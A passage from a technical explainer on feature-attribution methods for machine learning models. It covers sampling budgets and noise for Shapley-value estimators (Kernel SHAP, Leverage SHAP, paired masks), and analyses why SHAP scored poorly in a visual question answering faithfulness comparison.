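Applying AT2 takes less than half as long as one forward pass, even when some attention weights have to be recomputed because the model didn't store them. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes, the same as explaining 2,000 responses with 32 masks each, so AT2 saves compute only for people who want to explain many responses from the same model. AT2 also adds up one score per source, so it can't represent interactions like the one between A and B in the three-feature model.

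## Sampling budgets and noise

Attention weights, gradient saliency, leave-one-out and keep-one-in give the same scores every time, unless the replacement function is random. Expected gradients and the methods that sample orders or masks give slightly different scores each time, and the user chooses how many samples to draw. The compute budget of an explanation is the number of forward and backward passes used to produce it.

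| Method | Passes for n features | Random scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | None beyond the prediction itself | No |
| Gradient saliency | 1 forward, 1 backward | No |
| Leave-one-out, keep-one-in | n + 1 forward | No |
| Integrated gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward per step | Not with evenly spaced steps |
| Expected gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward per draw | Yes |
| Permutation sampling | n − 1 forward per order, plus 2 | Yes |
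| Kernel SHAP | 1 forward per mask, plus 2 | Yes |
| Average effect | 1 forward per mask | Yes |

### The standard error of a score

If a feature's credit has a standard deviation of σ from one draw to the next, the average of n independent draws has a standard error of σ/√n. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many draws.

In the three-feature model f = 0.1 + 0.6·min(1, a + b) + 0.2·c, a random order gives A 0.6 if A comes before B and 0 otherwise. The two cases are equally likely, so A's mean and standard deviation are both 0.3. The standard error of A's estimate is 0.095 with 10 orders and 0.03 with 100. C gets exactly 0.2 from every order, so A ranks below C when A comes before B in fewer than a third of the orders. This happens in 17 percent of runs with 10 orders, 2 percent with 30, and less than 0.1 percent with 100. B is equally likely to rank below C, so with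 10 orders C wrongly takes second place in 34 percent of runs.

Estimating integrated gradients from a single random point on the path gives the same σ. The slope for A is 0.6 in the first half of the path and 0 in the second, so one random value of α again gives A either 0.6 or 0. Each draw gives A and B the same value, so in 17 percent of runs with 10 draws, both fall below C and C ranks first. This cannot happen with random orders, because the estimates for A and B then always sum to 0.6.

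This noise is easier to detect, because the scores from one value of α sum to 1.4 or 0.2, whereas those from a random order always sum to the correct 0.8. It is also easier to avoid, because ten evenly spaced values of α, five in each half of the path, give A exactly 0.3. Expected gradients with several baselines also has noise from the random choice of baselines.

### What 1,000 passes buy

With permutation sampling, 1,000 passes are enough for 71 orders of 15 features or 28 orders of 36. Rerunning the full input at the end of every order reduces these counts to 66 and 27. For a feature whose credit varies as much as A's, the standard error is 0.036 with 71 orders and 0.057 with 28.

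Expected gradients get 500 draws from the same budget, however many features there are, because one backward pass computes the slopes for all of them. With σ = 0.3, the standard error is 0.013.

Average effect uses 1,000 masks, and each mask contributes to every feature's score, but the other features add noise. C always adds exactly 0.2 in f, but its estimated average effect has a standard error of about 0.016 because A and B may happen to be present more often in the masks that keep C. A similar shortcut for Shapley values separately estimates the average output with and without the feature. Musco and Witter (2024) say in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that this shortcut tends to do poorly in practice because both averages vary so much.

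Methods given the same number of passes can also take very different amounts of time. Hase and colleagues gave most of their methods 1,000 passes per explanation, including those needed to compute the faithfulness score. For 500 long medical texts and one BERT model, LIME took 2.5 hours, parallel local search 5 hours and integrated gradients 11 hours. Gradient saliency, which uses a single forward and backward pass, took 2.5 minutes.

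### Which masks Kernel SHAP draws

Kernel SHAP fits an additive model to the outputs on masked inputs. If the features contribute independently, any 14 suitable masks are enough to find the exact scores of 15 features. Noise comes from interactions, which the additive model cannot fit, so the choice of masks matters a great deal when features interact.

For 15 features, a third of the kernel's weight lies on the 30 masks that keep 1 or 14 features. Uniform sampling from all 32,768 masks picks one of these about once in 1,000 draws. If the regression corrects for this with the kernel's weights, each such mask counts as much as 1,716 masks that keep 7 or 8 features. By the standard formula (Σw)²/Σw², 1,000 uniform draws then have an effective sample size of about 8. With 36 features, the masks that keep 1 or 35 have a quarter of the weight and turn up about once in a billion uniform draws.

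Drawing masks in proportion to the kernel's weights, as Kernel SHAP normally does, avoids this problem. But weights that give the right exact solution are not necessarily the best sampling probabilities. Musco and Witter derive the probabilities from leverage scores instead. A mask's leverage score measures how strongly the regression's fitted value for that mask depends on the model's output for it. For a mask that keeps k of n features, the score is

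leverage = 1 / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is again the number of masks of that size, so every size is equally likely. To draw a mask, one picks a size at random from 1 to n − 1, then picks a random set of that size. The regression corrects for the difference from the kernel with weights proportional to 1/[k(n − k)], which differ by a factor of at most 4 for 15 features.

Musco and Witter call the resulting method Leverage SHAP. They prove that, for a fixed probability of failure, a number of runs proportional to n·log n + n/ε keeps the squared error below ε·γ times the squared size of the Shapley values. The factor γ measures how poorly the best additive model fits the outputs. On four small datasets, the median γ was between 0.14 and 0.40. They note that Chen and colleagues (2025) have since proved a guarantee for ordinary Kernel SHAP with a limited number of masks.

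### Pairing masks

The most effective improvement is also one of the simplest. Whenever the program draws a mask, it also runs the opposite mask, which keeps exactly the features that the first one hides. The regression then depends only on the difference between the two outputs:

v(S) − v(N without S) ≈ 2·Σφᵢ − [v(N) − v(none)], summed over the features i in S

In f, keeping only A gives 0.7 and keeping B and C gives 0.9. The difference, −0.2, equals twice A's Shapley value minus the sum of all three Shapley values (2·0.3 − 0.8). This relationship holds exactly for every mask and its complement in any model whose features interact only in pairs, as they do in f. With 15 features, 14 suitable pairs of masks would then give the exact Shapley values after 30 runs, including the full and empty inputs. Pairing also works for permutation sampling, where A comes before B in exactly one of an order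 and its reverse.

Pairing is no longer exact when three or more features interact. If a model outputs 1 only when its three features, A, B and C, are all present, each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the program draws the pairs for A and B but not the one for C, it assigns 1/2 each to A and B and 0 to C.

Covert and Lee compared four versions of Kernel SHAP on four datasets. Pairing reduced the number of samples needed for a given accuracy by a factor of 2.5 to 14, about 9 on average. They also tried replacing the matrix M, an average over the drawn masks, with its exact value. This removes any bias, but the estimate then needed 24 to 1,269 times as many samples as ordinary Kernel SHAP without pairing. The sampled matrix needs fewer samples because its errors offset errors in the average outputs. If one feature happens to appear too often in the sample, it affects both in the same way, and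 for an additive model the two errors cancel completely.

An earlier proof that pairing masks reduces the variance of each score covered only the unbiased version of Kernel SHAP. *Shapley Values* (2025) extends the theory to ordinary Kernel SHAP with paired masks. It proves that pairing helps and that the estimates approach a normal distribution as the sample grows, so confidence intervals can be calculated. In its example, a sample size of 256 gave very accurate estimates on average.

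### Error at equal budgets

Musco and Witter tested eight estimators on tree models, for which a specialized algorithm can compute exact Shapley values. Each estimator had about ten model evaluations per feature, or 100 for the ten-feature diabetes dataset and 120 for the twelve-feature Adult income dataset. The table shows the average squared error over 100 runs as a percentage of the squared size of the true scores.

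| Estimator | Diabetes (%) | Adult (%) | Communities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, no pairing | 5.9 | 6.0 | 11.8 |
| Leverage sampling, no pairing | 3.3 | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| Permutation sampling, SHAP library | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Kernel SHAP, SHAP library | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Kernel SHAP, paired | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Leverage SHAP, paired | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Pairing masks reduced error much more than leverage sampling did, cutting the squared error of Leverage SHAP by a factor of about four or more at every budget. Across all datasets and budgets, Leverage SHAP's squared error was on average half that of the SHAP library's Kernel SHAP, which also pairs its masks. This means its error was about 29 percent smaller, or that it could match Kernel SHAP's error with roughly half as many runs.

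Leverage SHAP also avoids drawing the same mask twice. This roughly halved the squared error in typical cases with few features, but it hardly mattered with many features, where repeats are rare. The released program also stratifies by size, fixing the number of masks of each size in advance. A version with random counts did about equally well, so stratification added little once the masks were paired.

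The trees in these models are at most four splits deep, so each can combine at most four features. Neural networks can combine many more, and pairing may help them less. The ranking of estimators could also change when the model's outputs are themselves noisy. Musco and Witter added random noise to the outputs and found that Leverage SHAP stayed ahead at low and moderate noise levels, but not always at the highest.

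### Deciding when a ranking is stable

Covert and Lee propose a stopping rule for Kernel SHAP. Sampling ends when the largest standard error falls below a chosen fraction t of the gap between the highest and lowest scores, with t = 0.01 as an example. The standard errors come from splitting the sample into batches, computing a separate estimate from each, and measuring how much these vary. Because the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the program can also forecast the sample size it will need:

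n ≈ (1/t²) · (largest σ / gap between highest and lowest score)²

Their forecasts were somewhat too high at first and improved as more samples came in.

For permutation sampling in f, where σ is 0.3 and the gap is 0.1, the formula gives 90,000 orders. But 100 orders rank A above C in more than 99.9 percent of runs, so a faithfulness test that uses only the ranking needs much less precision than the rule requires.

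We can check whether one feature really ranks above another by taking the difference between their credits in each order. For A and C, this difference is either 0.4 or −0.2, with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. After 10 orders the average is about one standard error above zero, which is weak evidence, and after 100 it is more than three. The standard errors of the two separate scores are not enough for this check, because the credits may be correlated. The credits for A and B each have a standard deviation of 0.3, but their difference has a standard deviation of 0.6, because one credit is high whenever the other is low.

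Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Provably Stable Feature Rankings with SHAP and LIME*, use statistical tests of this kind to find how many of the top ranks are stable, or to keep sampling until a chosen number are. Exact ties such as A and B never become stable, so a program also needs a maximum budget. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend only on which features are above each cut-off, not on their order within the group.

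### Long prompts and learned estimators

With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a single order takes 1,001 runs, including those on the full and empty inputs, so 1,000 passes are not enough for even one. Some methods for long prompts reduce the cost by assuming that only a few features and interactions matter. We can write f as

f = 0.1 + 0.6·a + 0.6·b − 0.6·a·b + 0.2·c

which has only four terms besides the constant. Adding 997 irrelevant tokens would increase the number of possible terms enormously but leave these four unchanged. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses techniques from signal processing to find the few large terms from the outputs on a limited number of masked prompts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead fits decision trees to those outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. Both methods can report that A and B are substitutes. If the output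 depends on many small interactions, the assumption fails.

Another way to save runs is to share information between inputs. A network trained to predict Shapley values, like the one for vision transformers described earlier, explains a new input in one pass and gives the same scores every time. Those scores still contain errors, and unlike sampling noise, these errors do not shrink with repeated computation. Musco and Witter treat this approach as a separate problem from estimating scores for a single input, because it requires many other inputs to learn from.

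### What larger budgets changed in practice

Hase and colleagues tested how their search methods did with less compute. Their main experiments allowed 1,000 passes for each share of tokens to keep or hide. In a second comparison, the search methods had 1,000 passes for all four shares together, or 250 each. LIME still had 1,000, because one set of its scores is enough to pick the top tokens for every share. The table shows comprehensiveness for counterfactually trained BERT models, in percentage points.

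| Method | Evidence Inference, 250 passes | Evidence Inference, 1,000 passes | MultiRC, 250 passes | MultiRC, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel local search | 25.27 | 38.71 | 17.46 | 26.96 |
| Random search | 23.65 | 26.50 | 19.95 | 22.79 |
| LIME | n/a | 33.97 | n/a | 28.57 |

On Evidence Inference, a dataset of medical trial reports, LIME beat parallel local search at the smaller budget and lost to it at the larger one. On MultiRC, parallel local search did worse than random search with 250 passes and better with 1,000. Parallel local search runs ten searches, so a budget of 250 leaves only 25 steps for each, which may be too few to improve much on a random start. Across all six datasets and both kinds of training, the search methods still beat LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons at the reduced budget, and LIME won 8. Which method is best can therefore depend on the budget, and on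 whether the user needs explanations of several lengths.

Larger budgets made no clear difference when Ying and colleagues used explanations to train models. They trained a model to answer questions about computer-generated scenes and rewarded it when its attributions agreed with human judgments of which objects mattered. The table shows the model's accuracy, in percent, by the number of additional forward and backward passes per explanation.

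| Method | 0 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 71.07 | | | | |
| Gradient saliency | | 71.03 | | | |
| Expected gradients | | | 71.80 | 71.75 | 71.54 |
| Leave-one-out | | 70.89 | 71.11 | 70.99 | |
| Keep-one-in | | | 71.04 | 71.16 | |
| Kernel SHAP | | | 71.05 | 71.18 | 71.18 |
| Average effect | | | 71.05 | 71.03 | 71.15 |

Two passes are too few to score 15 objects by masking, so with small budgets the masking methods scored only a few objects per example and ignored the rest. Even so, between 2 and 30 passes, accuracy rose by only 0.13 points with Kernel SHAP and fell by 0.26 with expected gradients. Both changes are smaller than the uncertainty of about 0.6 points in the test accuracy of similar models. When the researchers combined this objective with three others, gradient saliency did best, with 72.55 percent accuracy compared with 72.43 for expected gradients.

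Ying and colleagues point out that training computes a very large number of explanations. In 50 passes over 83,000 examples, it computes about four million, and each changes the model's weights only slightly. Errors in different directions can largely cancel over so many updates, but not perfectly, because the training objective is not a linear function of the scores.

A faithfulness test, by contrast, ranks each noisy set of scores before averaging anything. In f, the correct Shapley ranking has a comprehensiveness of 0.3. With 10 random orders per explanation, C ranks second in 34 percent of runs, where comprehensiveness drops to 0.1, so the expected comprehensiveness is 0.23. Testing a million inputs of this kind would measure the 0.23 very precisely but would not bring it closer to 0.3. Only more draws per explanation can do that, which is why Ying and colleagues gave the random methods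 1,000 passes in their faithfulness test. Noise can also improve a score by accident. Expected sufficiency in f improves from 0.20 to 0.17 because the Shapley ranking is not the best one for sufficiency.

### Noise from test inputs and model seeds

Even a method with no random draws has an uncertain average score, because another sample of test inputs or another training run would give a different result. Ying and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap. They resample their models and test examples with replacement 10,000 times, recompute the average each time, and use the middle 95 percent of the results as the confidence interval.

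The number of models can matter more than the number of inputs. Suppose a method's average score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, and its scores on single inputs vary with a standard deviation of 30. With 10 models and 500 inputs, the standard error is about

√(5²/10 + 30²/500) ≈ 2.1 points

Testing 5,000 inputs instead would reduce it only to 1.6, because the same ten models would still account for most of the uncertainty.

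Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT models for each dataset. On Evidence Inference with standard training, parallel local search with 250 passes per cut-off had a comprehensiveness of 41.90 ± 8.96 (95 percent interval), while LIME had 47.61 ± 5.66. The methods may still differ even though these intervals overlap. Both explain the same models and inputs, so some of the variation affects them equally and cancels when we compare their scores case by case.

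## Seven methods compared on visual question answering, and why SHAP scored badly

In 2022, Ying and colleagues compared seven attribution methods on models that answer questions about pictures. On computer-generated scenes, keep-one-in did best, while SHAP and average effect did far worse than the other five. The researchers call this surprising but do not explain it. Sampling noise should rarely have hidden an important object, because the sampling methods had 1,000 passes per explanation and only 15 objects to score.

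### Models, objects and replacements

The comparison was a preliminary step. Ying and colleagues wanted to train models to rely on the parts of a picture that people consider important, and they needed a faithful attribution method to measure the results. They tested the methods on UpDn, which weights the detected objects according to the question, using three datasets:

| Dataset | Pictures | Source of the importance labels | Objects per picture | Accuracy (%) |
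|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | Computer-generated scenes | Exact outlines of the objects relevant to each question | 15 | 71.7 |
| GQA | Photographs | Labels of the objects needed for each answer | 36 | 51.6 |
| VQA-HAT | Photographs | People who used a mouse to sharpen parts of a blurred picture | 36 | 38.0 |

The accuracy figure for VQA-HAT covers only a harder type of question. As Hase and colleagues recommend, the researchers also trained the models on pictures with random objects masked, so masked inputs resembled their training data.

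Masking can hide only objects, so the model always receives the question and can often predict the answer from it. Given only the unimportant objects, models trained this way still gave their predicted answer an average probability of 61 percent. So even a perfect ranking of the objects may not score high on comprehensiveness.

To choose a replacement for hidden objects, Ying and colleagues trained models with each of five candidates and compared the models' accuracy on CLEVR-XAI. They tested the candidates under two training objectives that use importance labels, and computed attributions with leave-one-out.

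| Replacement for an object's vector | First objective (%) | Second objective (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All negative ones | 68.29 | 70.67 | 69.48 |
| The original plus random noise | 68.80 | 69.94 | 69.37 |
| All zeros | 68.41 | 68.55 | 68.48 |
| The vector of another object | 67.54 | 69.25 | 68.40 |
| Shuffled entries of the hidden vectors | 43.10 | 46.10 | 44.60 |

Replacing an object's vector with negative ones gave the highest accuracy, 0.11 points above adding noise. Accuracy shows how useful a replacement is for training but not how well it hides an object, since noise scored nearly as well despite leaving the original vector partly intact. Still, choosing negative ones doesn't put any of the masking methods at a disadvantage, because they all use the same replacement as the test.

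### Scores for the predicted answer

Leave-one-out and keep-one-in used one pass per object, 15 or 36 in total, while SHAP, average effect and expected gradients used 1,000. The table shows the results for attributions that explain the model's predicted answer. All scores are in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Method | CLEVR-XAI sufficiency | VQA-HAT sufficiency | GQA sufficiency | CLEVR-XAI comprehensiveness | VQA-HAT comprehensiveness | GQA comprehensiveness |
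|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-one-in | −5.17 ± 0.32 | −3.45 ± 7.34 | 6.05 ± 7.61 | 22.43 ± 1.14 | 10.61 ± 4.31 | 7.81 ± 2.68 |
| Leave-one-out | −5.01 ± 0.24 | −2.51 ± 6.97 | −3.32 ± 0.33 | 14.34 ± 0.82 | 9.86 ± 3.99 | 9.26 ± 1.82 |
| Attention | 1.19 ± 0.30 | 4.08 ± 4.48 | 0.08 ± 0.40 | 20.46 ± 0.72 | 9.06 ± 2.83 | 11.29 ± 1.65 |
| Expected gradients | 5.15 ± 1.92 | 3.41 ± 5.06 | 0.25 ± 0.38 | 12.39 ± 2.05 | 9.20 ± 2.91 | 7.90 ± 1.80 |
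| Gradient saliency | 8.80 ± 1.79 | 8.06 ± 4.24 | 14.76 ± 1.67 | 12.70 ± 1.20 | 5.70 ± 4.33 | 1.60 ± 1.23 |
| SHAP | 17.06 ± 0.73 | 36.12 ± 12.57 | 15.25 ± 7.98 | 2.86 ± 0.19 | 2.20 ± 3.03 | 0.04 ± 0.14 |
| Average effect | 17.35 ± 0.71 | 7.51 ± 3.30 | 1.69 ± 0.14 | 2.83 ± 0.18 | 3.79 ± 4.58 | 0.14 ± 0.22 |

Ying and colleagues used the average of the two scores to choose keep-one-in for CLEVR-XAI and VQA-HAT, and leave-one-out for GQA. They list both methods, along with attention, among the best on all three datasets.

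The results for CLEVR-XAI are precise enough to rank most of the methods. Keep-one-in and leave-one-out have almost the same sufficiency, but keep-one-in is 8 points better on comprehensiveness. Overlapping boxes could explain this gap, though the study does not test this. An object detector often draws several boxes around one object, and hiding one has little effect because the others still show the object. Leave-one-out therefore gives each of these boxes a low score, while keep-one-in gives each a high one. Ranking them all near the top improves comprehensiveness.

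On VQA-HAT, the intervals are too wide to separate the leading methods. The interval for keep-one-in's sufficiency runs from about −11 to 4, which includes the estimates for leave-one-out and expected gradients and nearly reaches attention's. SHAP's sufficiency is still clearly worse than every other method's. On GQA, hiding the objects that average effect ranks highest barely changes the model's confidence, but its sufficiency is much better than gradient saliency's, so it isn't among the worst methods on every measure.

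The scores also depend heavily on how the models were trained. For models without masked training, keep-one-in had a sufficiency of 34.66 and a comprehensiveness of 47.56 on CLEVR-XAI. Masked training improved sufficiency by about 40 points but lowered comprehensiveness by 25.

### Explaining the true answer instead

Ying and colleagues also computed attributions for the true answer, but the test still measured confidence in the predicted answer. Attention is missing from this table because its weights are the same for every answer.

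| Method | CLEVR-XAI sufficiency | VQA-HAT sufficiency | GQA sufficiency | CLEVR-XAI comprehensiveness | VQA-HAT comprehensiveness | GQA comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-one-in | 3.25 ± 0.73 | 7.71 ± 3.57 | 19.63 ± 6.27 | 18.23 ± 0.77 | 5.40 ± 2.28 | 3.62 ± 1.24 |
| Leave-one-out | 2.62 ± 0.73 | 5.75 ± 4.04 | 5.31 ± 1.62 | 9.67 ± 0.48 | 4.35 ± 1.82 | 3.14 ± 0.82 |
| Expected gradients | 9.71 ± 1.12 | 6.12 ± 3.85 | 5.00 ± 1.22 | 9.78 ± 1.58 | 6.91 ± 3.46 | 4.43 ± 0.99 |
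| Gradient saliency | 5.04 ± 1.08 | 13.21 ± 2.32 | 15.64 ± 2.27 | 16.01 ± 0.83 | 5.46 ± 3.44 | 3.00 ± 0.97 |
| SHAP | 17.07 ± 0.76 | 33.87 ± 12.60 | 13.53 ± 7.07 | 2.84 ± 0.19 | 2.11 ± 2.82 | 0.04 ± 0.16 |
| Average effect | 17.46 ± 0.72 | 7.38 ± 3.37 | 1.68 ± 0.14 | 2.74 ± 0.20 | 3.88 ± 4.52 | 0.14 ± 0.22 |

Keep-one-in, leave-one-out and expected gradients did worse on both measures on every dataset. Only wrong predictions can cause this difference, because otherwise the predicted and true answers are the same. On CLEVR-XAI, about 28 percent of predictions were wrong and keep-one-in's average sufficiency worsened by 8.4 points, so its sufficiency on the wrong predictions must have worsened by about 30 points.

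Gradient saliency is an exception on CLEVR-XAI, where explaining the true answer improved both scores by more than 3 points. The study gives no reason. SHAP and average effect are also exceptions there, because their scores hardly changed.

### What the gradient methods computed

Gradient saliency added up the slopes of all the numbers in an object's vector. Hiding an object changes each number x to −1, a difference of x + 1, so a linear estimate of the resulting drop in output is

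Σ slope · (x + 1) = Σ slope · x + Σ slope

Gradient saliency includes only the last term, so it can rank objects poorly for this test even when the output is a linear function of the object's vector.

The study describes expected gradients inconsistently. In one appendix, the baseline inputs come from the training data, as is normal for the method. In another, on compute budgets, there is a single baseline in which every object is a vector of negative ones. If the faithfulness test also used this fixed baseline, the method was integrated gradients with random steps. The baseline would also have matched the replacement used in the test, and each slope would have been multiplied by x + 1, as in the linear estimate.

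The printed formula for expected gradients also has the wrong sign. It multiplies the gradient by x′ − x, the baseline minus the input, instead of x − x′, so code that followed it literally would rank the objects in reverse order. The error is probably only in the text, because expected gradients had a comprehensiveness of 12.39 on CLEVR-XAI and a sufficiency of 0.25 on GQA, which would be surprisingly good for a reversed ranking. The formula for training models to agree with human importance labels has a similar problem. Minimizing it as printed would reduce agreement, yet agreement rose in the experiments.

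### Possible causes of SHAP's scores

An explanation of SHAP's scores should also account for those of average effect, a method that uses the same kind of random masks but no regression. On CLEVR-XAI, the two methods have almost identical scores, whichever answer they explain. Their four sufficiency scores are within 0.4 points of each other, and their four comprehensiveness scores are within 0.12.

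Four random rankings would produce the same pattern. A ranking can be insensitive to the explained answer and still do well, as attention does, if it identifies objects relevant to the question. The rankings from SHAP and average effect seem to contain little information about which objects matter to either the question or the answer. The study reports no scores for a random ranking, so we can't check this directly.

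**Sampling noise** is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Suppose average effect compares about 500 masked inputs that keep an object with 500 that hide it. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5, and the standard error of the difference is at most

0.5 · √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.03

An object that raises confidence by 10 points would therefore score at least three standard errors above zero. The definition of average effect could also mean that each object has its own pairs of masks that differ only in that object, which would leave about 33 pairs per object. An irrelevant object would still score close to zero, because adding it changes little in any pair.

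LIME also fits a regression to the outputs on random masks. In Hase and colleagues' experiments on text, it was the best of the methods that score each token, with a budget of about 1,000 passes. Regression on random masks can therefore produce useful rankings at this budget.

The choice of masks could have harmed SHAP. The appendix fits the regression with Shapley weights but does not give the probability of drawing each mask. If the program drew every mask with equal probability, the regression would have had to estimate 15 scores from about eight masks' worth of information, which would make the ranking mostly noise. If it drew masks in proportion to their Shapley weights, it would have counted those weights twice. Average effect uses no weights, so neither problem explains its poor scores on CLEVR-XAI.

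The choice of masks might help explain why the methods differ on photographs. On GQA, SHAP's sufficiency was 15.25 and average effect's was 1.69, and the difference was even larger on VQA-HAT. Two random rankings would have the same expected scores, so at least one of the methods must differ from random on these datasets. Average effect may have identified some useful objects, or SHAP may have favored objects that mislead the model when shown with only a few others. Scoring a random ranking would also help decide between these possibilities.

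**Interactions** can give even exact Shapley values a poor test score, but they would have to be of an unusual kind here. If objects interact only in pairs, then

Shapley value = (leave-one-out + keep-one-in) / 2

Keep-one-in includes none of an object's interactions with other objects, leave-one-out includes all of them, and the Shapley value includes half of each, because the other object comes first in half of all orders. Average effect converges to the same number as the Shapley value if the masks keep each object with a probability of one half. Keep-one-in and leave-one-out both did well on CLEVR-XAI, with comprehensiveness scores of 22.43 and 14.34. The Shapley value is their average, so it would be strange for it to score only 2.86.

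Interactions among three or more objects are plausible, because some CLEVR-XAI questions ask the model to count objects or compare the sizes of two groups. But to explain SHAP's low score, these interactions would have to make the important objects look unimportant on average, even though they stand out when hidden or shown alone. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, 2024) reports that a method based on interactions identifies influential pixels better than Shapley values do. This supports the idea that interactions can put Shapley values at a disadvantage, but does not explain why the rankings on CLEVR-XAI look random.

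**A reversed ranking** would also score badly, but probably in a different pattern. Its top half is the bottom half of the original ranking, so hiding it leaves the original top half. For leave-one-out on CLEVR-XAI, keeping only the top-ranked objects raised confidence by 5 points on average, so the reversed ranking would probably have a comprehensiveness near zero or below. SHAP's was 2.86 ± 0.19. A reversed ranking should also do better when it explains the true answer, because it would then be less likely to rank the objects that support the predicted answer last. SHAP shows no such effect on CLEVR-XAI. It does slightly better with the true answer on the other two datasets, but the differences are much smaller than the intervals.

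A coding error in a step that SHAP and average effect share would best fit the CLEVR-XAI results. For example, the program might match masks with the wrong outputs or assign scores to the wrong objects. The steps that rank objects and compute faithfulness scores are less likely to be at fault, since the other methods presumably use them too.

During training, Ying and colleagues saved compute by scoring only a few objects per picture, and this shortcut is one possible cause of SHAP's poor score. If it had remained active for SHAP and average effect in the faithfulness test, most objects would have had no score, and their order would have been largely arbitrary. Leave-one-out and keep-one-in would not have been affected, because their budget equaled the number of objects. This is a conjecture with no direct evidence, but Ying and colleagues have published their code, including the training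 and metric scripts, so others can check the SHAP routine.

The published scores therefore suggest a problem with how the study computed SHAP and average effect, at least on CLEVR-XAI, more than a weakness of Shapley values. This is an inference from the pattern of results, and it does not explain the large difference between the two methods on photographs.

### How exact Shapley values could settle it

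A CLEVR-XAI picture with 15 objects has 32,768 possible masks, so a researcher could run the model on all of them and compute exact Shapley values. For 500 pictures, this would take about 16.4 million forward passes. Training UpDn took about 4.2 million forward and backward passes, which ran in about an hour on a consumer graphics card. Even if each forward pass took as long as a forward and backward pass together, the calculation would take about four hours per model.

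The same outputs would also give the exact average effect, the expected scores of a random ranking, and the best possible set of objects at each cut-off. If exact Shapley values had a comprehensiveness close to 3, interactions would explain SHAP's poor score. If they did about as well as leave-one-out and keep-one-in, the cause would be the sampling or the code.

Two checks that need less compute would narrow down the causes first. The first is to average the leave-one-out and keep-one-in scores, which takes only 32 passes per picture, including the full and empty inputs. If this average did well in the test, pairwise interactions could not be the cause. The second is to run SHAP twice with different random masks, which would help to separate noise from other errors. Noise would make the two rankings disagree, whereas interactions or a consistent error would produce similar rankings.

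Exact calculation is impossible for the pictures with 36 objects, which have about 69 billion masks each. For these pictures, researchers would have to compare several sampling methods and increase the number of samples until the rankings stopped changing.

### Why the gradient was useful for training

Gradient saliency was not among the most faithful methods, but Ying and colleagues chose it for VisFIS, their training method. VisFIS adds four objectives to the usual one of answering correctly:

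- **Sufficiency:** give the correct answer when only the important objects are visible.
- **Uncertainty:** give all answers equal probability when only the unimportant objects are visible.
- **Alignment:** produce attribution scores similar to the human importance scores.
- **Invariance:** produce attribution scores close to zero for unimportant objects.

Only alignment and invariance need an attribution method. Sufficiency and uncertainty use the human labels to decide which objects to hide.

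The evidence that gradient saliency is best is weak. In the final comparison on CLEVR-XAI, models trained with gradient saliency were 0.12 points more accurate than those trained with expected gradients and 0.63 points more accurate than those trained with keep-one-in. These are averages over only five training runs, and the 0.12-point difference is too small to distinguish the two gradient methods. The comparison also left out SHAP, average effect, leave-one-out and attention.

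Gradient saliency and keep-one-in explained the true answer, while expected gradients explained the predicted one. Gradient saliency for the true answer, the version used for training, was at least as faithful as expected gradients on CLEVR-XAI. Its sufficiency was about the same (5.04 compared with 5.15) and its comprehensiveness was better (16.01 compared with 12.39).

Keep-one-in was even more faithful, but a less faithful method can be more useful for training. One reason may be the small compute budget. A single backward pass scores all 15 objects, so each training example can correct how the model uses all of them. With the same budget, keep-one-in scores only one or two objects.

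A second possible reason is that the methods train different parts of the model's behavior. Ying and colleagues did not let the leave-one-out, keep-one-in, SHAP and expected gradients objectives change the model's output on the complete picture. For example, the leave-one-out score is the difference between the outputs on the complete picture and the masked one, and training could adjust only the output on the masked picture. The gradient objective changes how the model responds to small changes in the complete picture. The accuracy tests also use complete pictures, which may give the gradient objective an advantage. Ying and colleagues did not test either reason.

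VisFIS raised accuracy on CLEVR-XAI from 71.37 to 72.82 percent, and from 36.80 to 43.78 percent on a second test set with a different mix of question types. When the researchers replaced the human importance labels with random ones, accuracy fell to 69.70 and 33.28 percent, so the improvement depended on the labels. Each of the four objectives raised accuracy on the second test set when used alone. Alignment helped most (41.61 percent) and uncertainty least (38.34 percent).

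### When agreement with people is informative

Across the models trained on CLEVR-XAI, average plausibility correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.14 ± 0.19), which gives little support to the idea that VisFIS works by making attributions more plausible. Ying and colleagues therefore looked at individual predictions, measuring plausibility by how closely the model's ranking of the objects matched the human ranking.

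They sorted the explanations into three groups by faithfulness. For sufficiency, keeping only the top objects lowered confidence by at most 1 point in the best group and by at least 25 in the worst. For comprehensiveness, removing the top objects lowered confidence by at least 40 points in the best group and by less than 20 in the worst. Plausibility correlated with accuracy only among the faithful explanations.

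The main trend, though sometimes weaker, held for both faithfulness scores, on both test sets, on GQA and VQA-HAT, and for LXMERT, a transformer that answers the same kind of question. When an explanation highlights the wrong objects, this suggests that the model relied on them only if the explanation is faithful; otherwise, the model may have used the right ones. SHAP's rankings seem to be near random on CLEVR-XAI, so checking whether they match human judgment would reveal little about these models.

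This also helps explain how models with implausible attributions can be accurate. In the models with the lowest average plausibility, 51 percent of the least plausible explanations were in the worst sufficiency group and 22 percent were in the best. In models with medium plausibility, 2 percent were in the worst group and 85 percent were in the best. Disagreement with people was therefore much weaker evidence of a mistake in the low-plausibility models.

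Averages over a whole model were less informative. Accuracy on the ordinary test set had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on the second test set. Adding average plausibility and faithfulness did not improve the prediction (0.861). Adding the model's average confidence raised the correlation to 0.907 for UpDn on CLEVR-XAI but did not help for LXMERT.

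## Results on text classifiers, vision transformers and large language models

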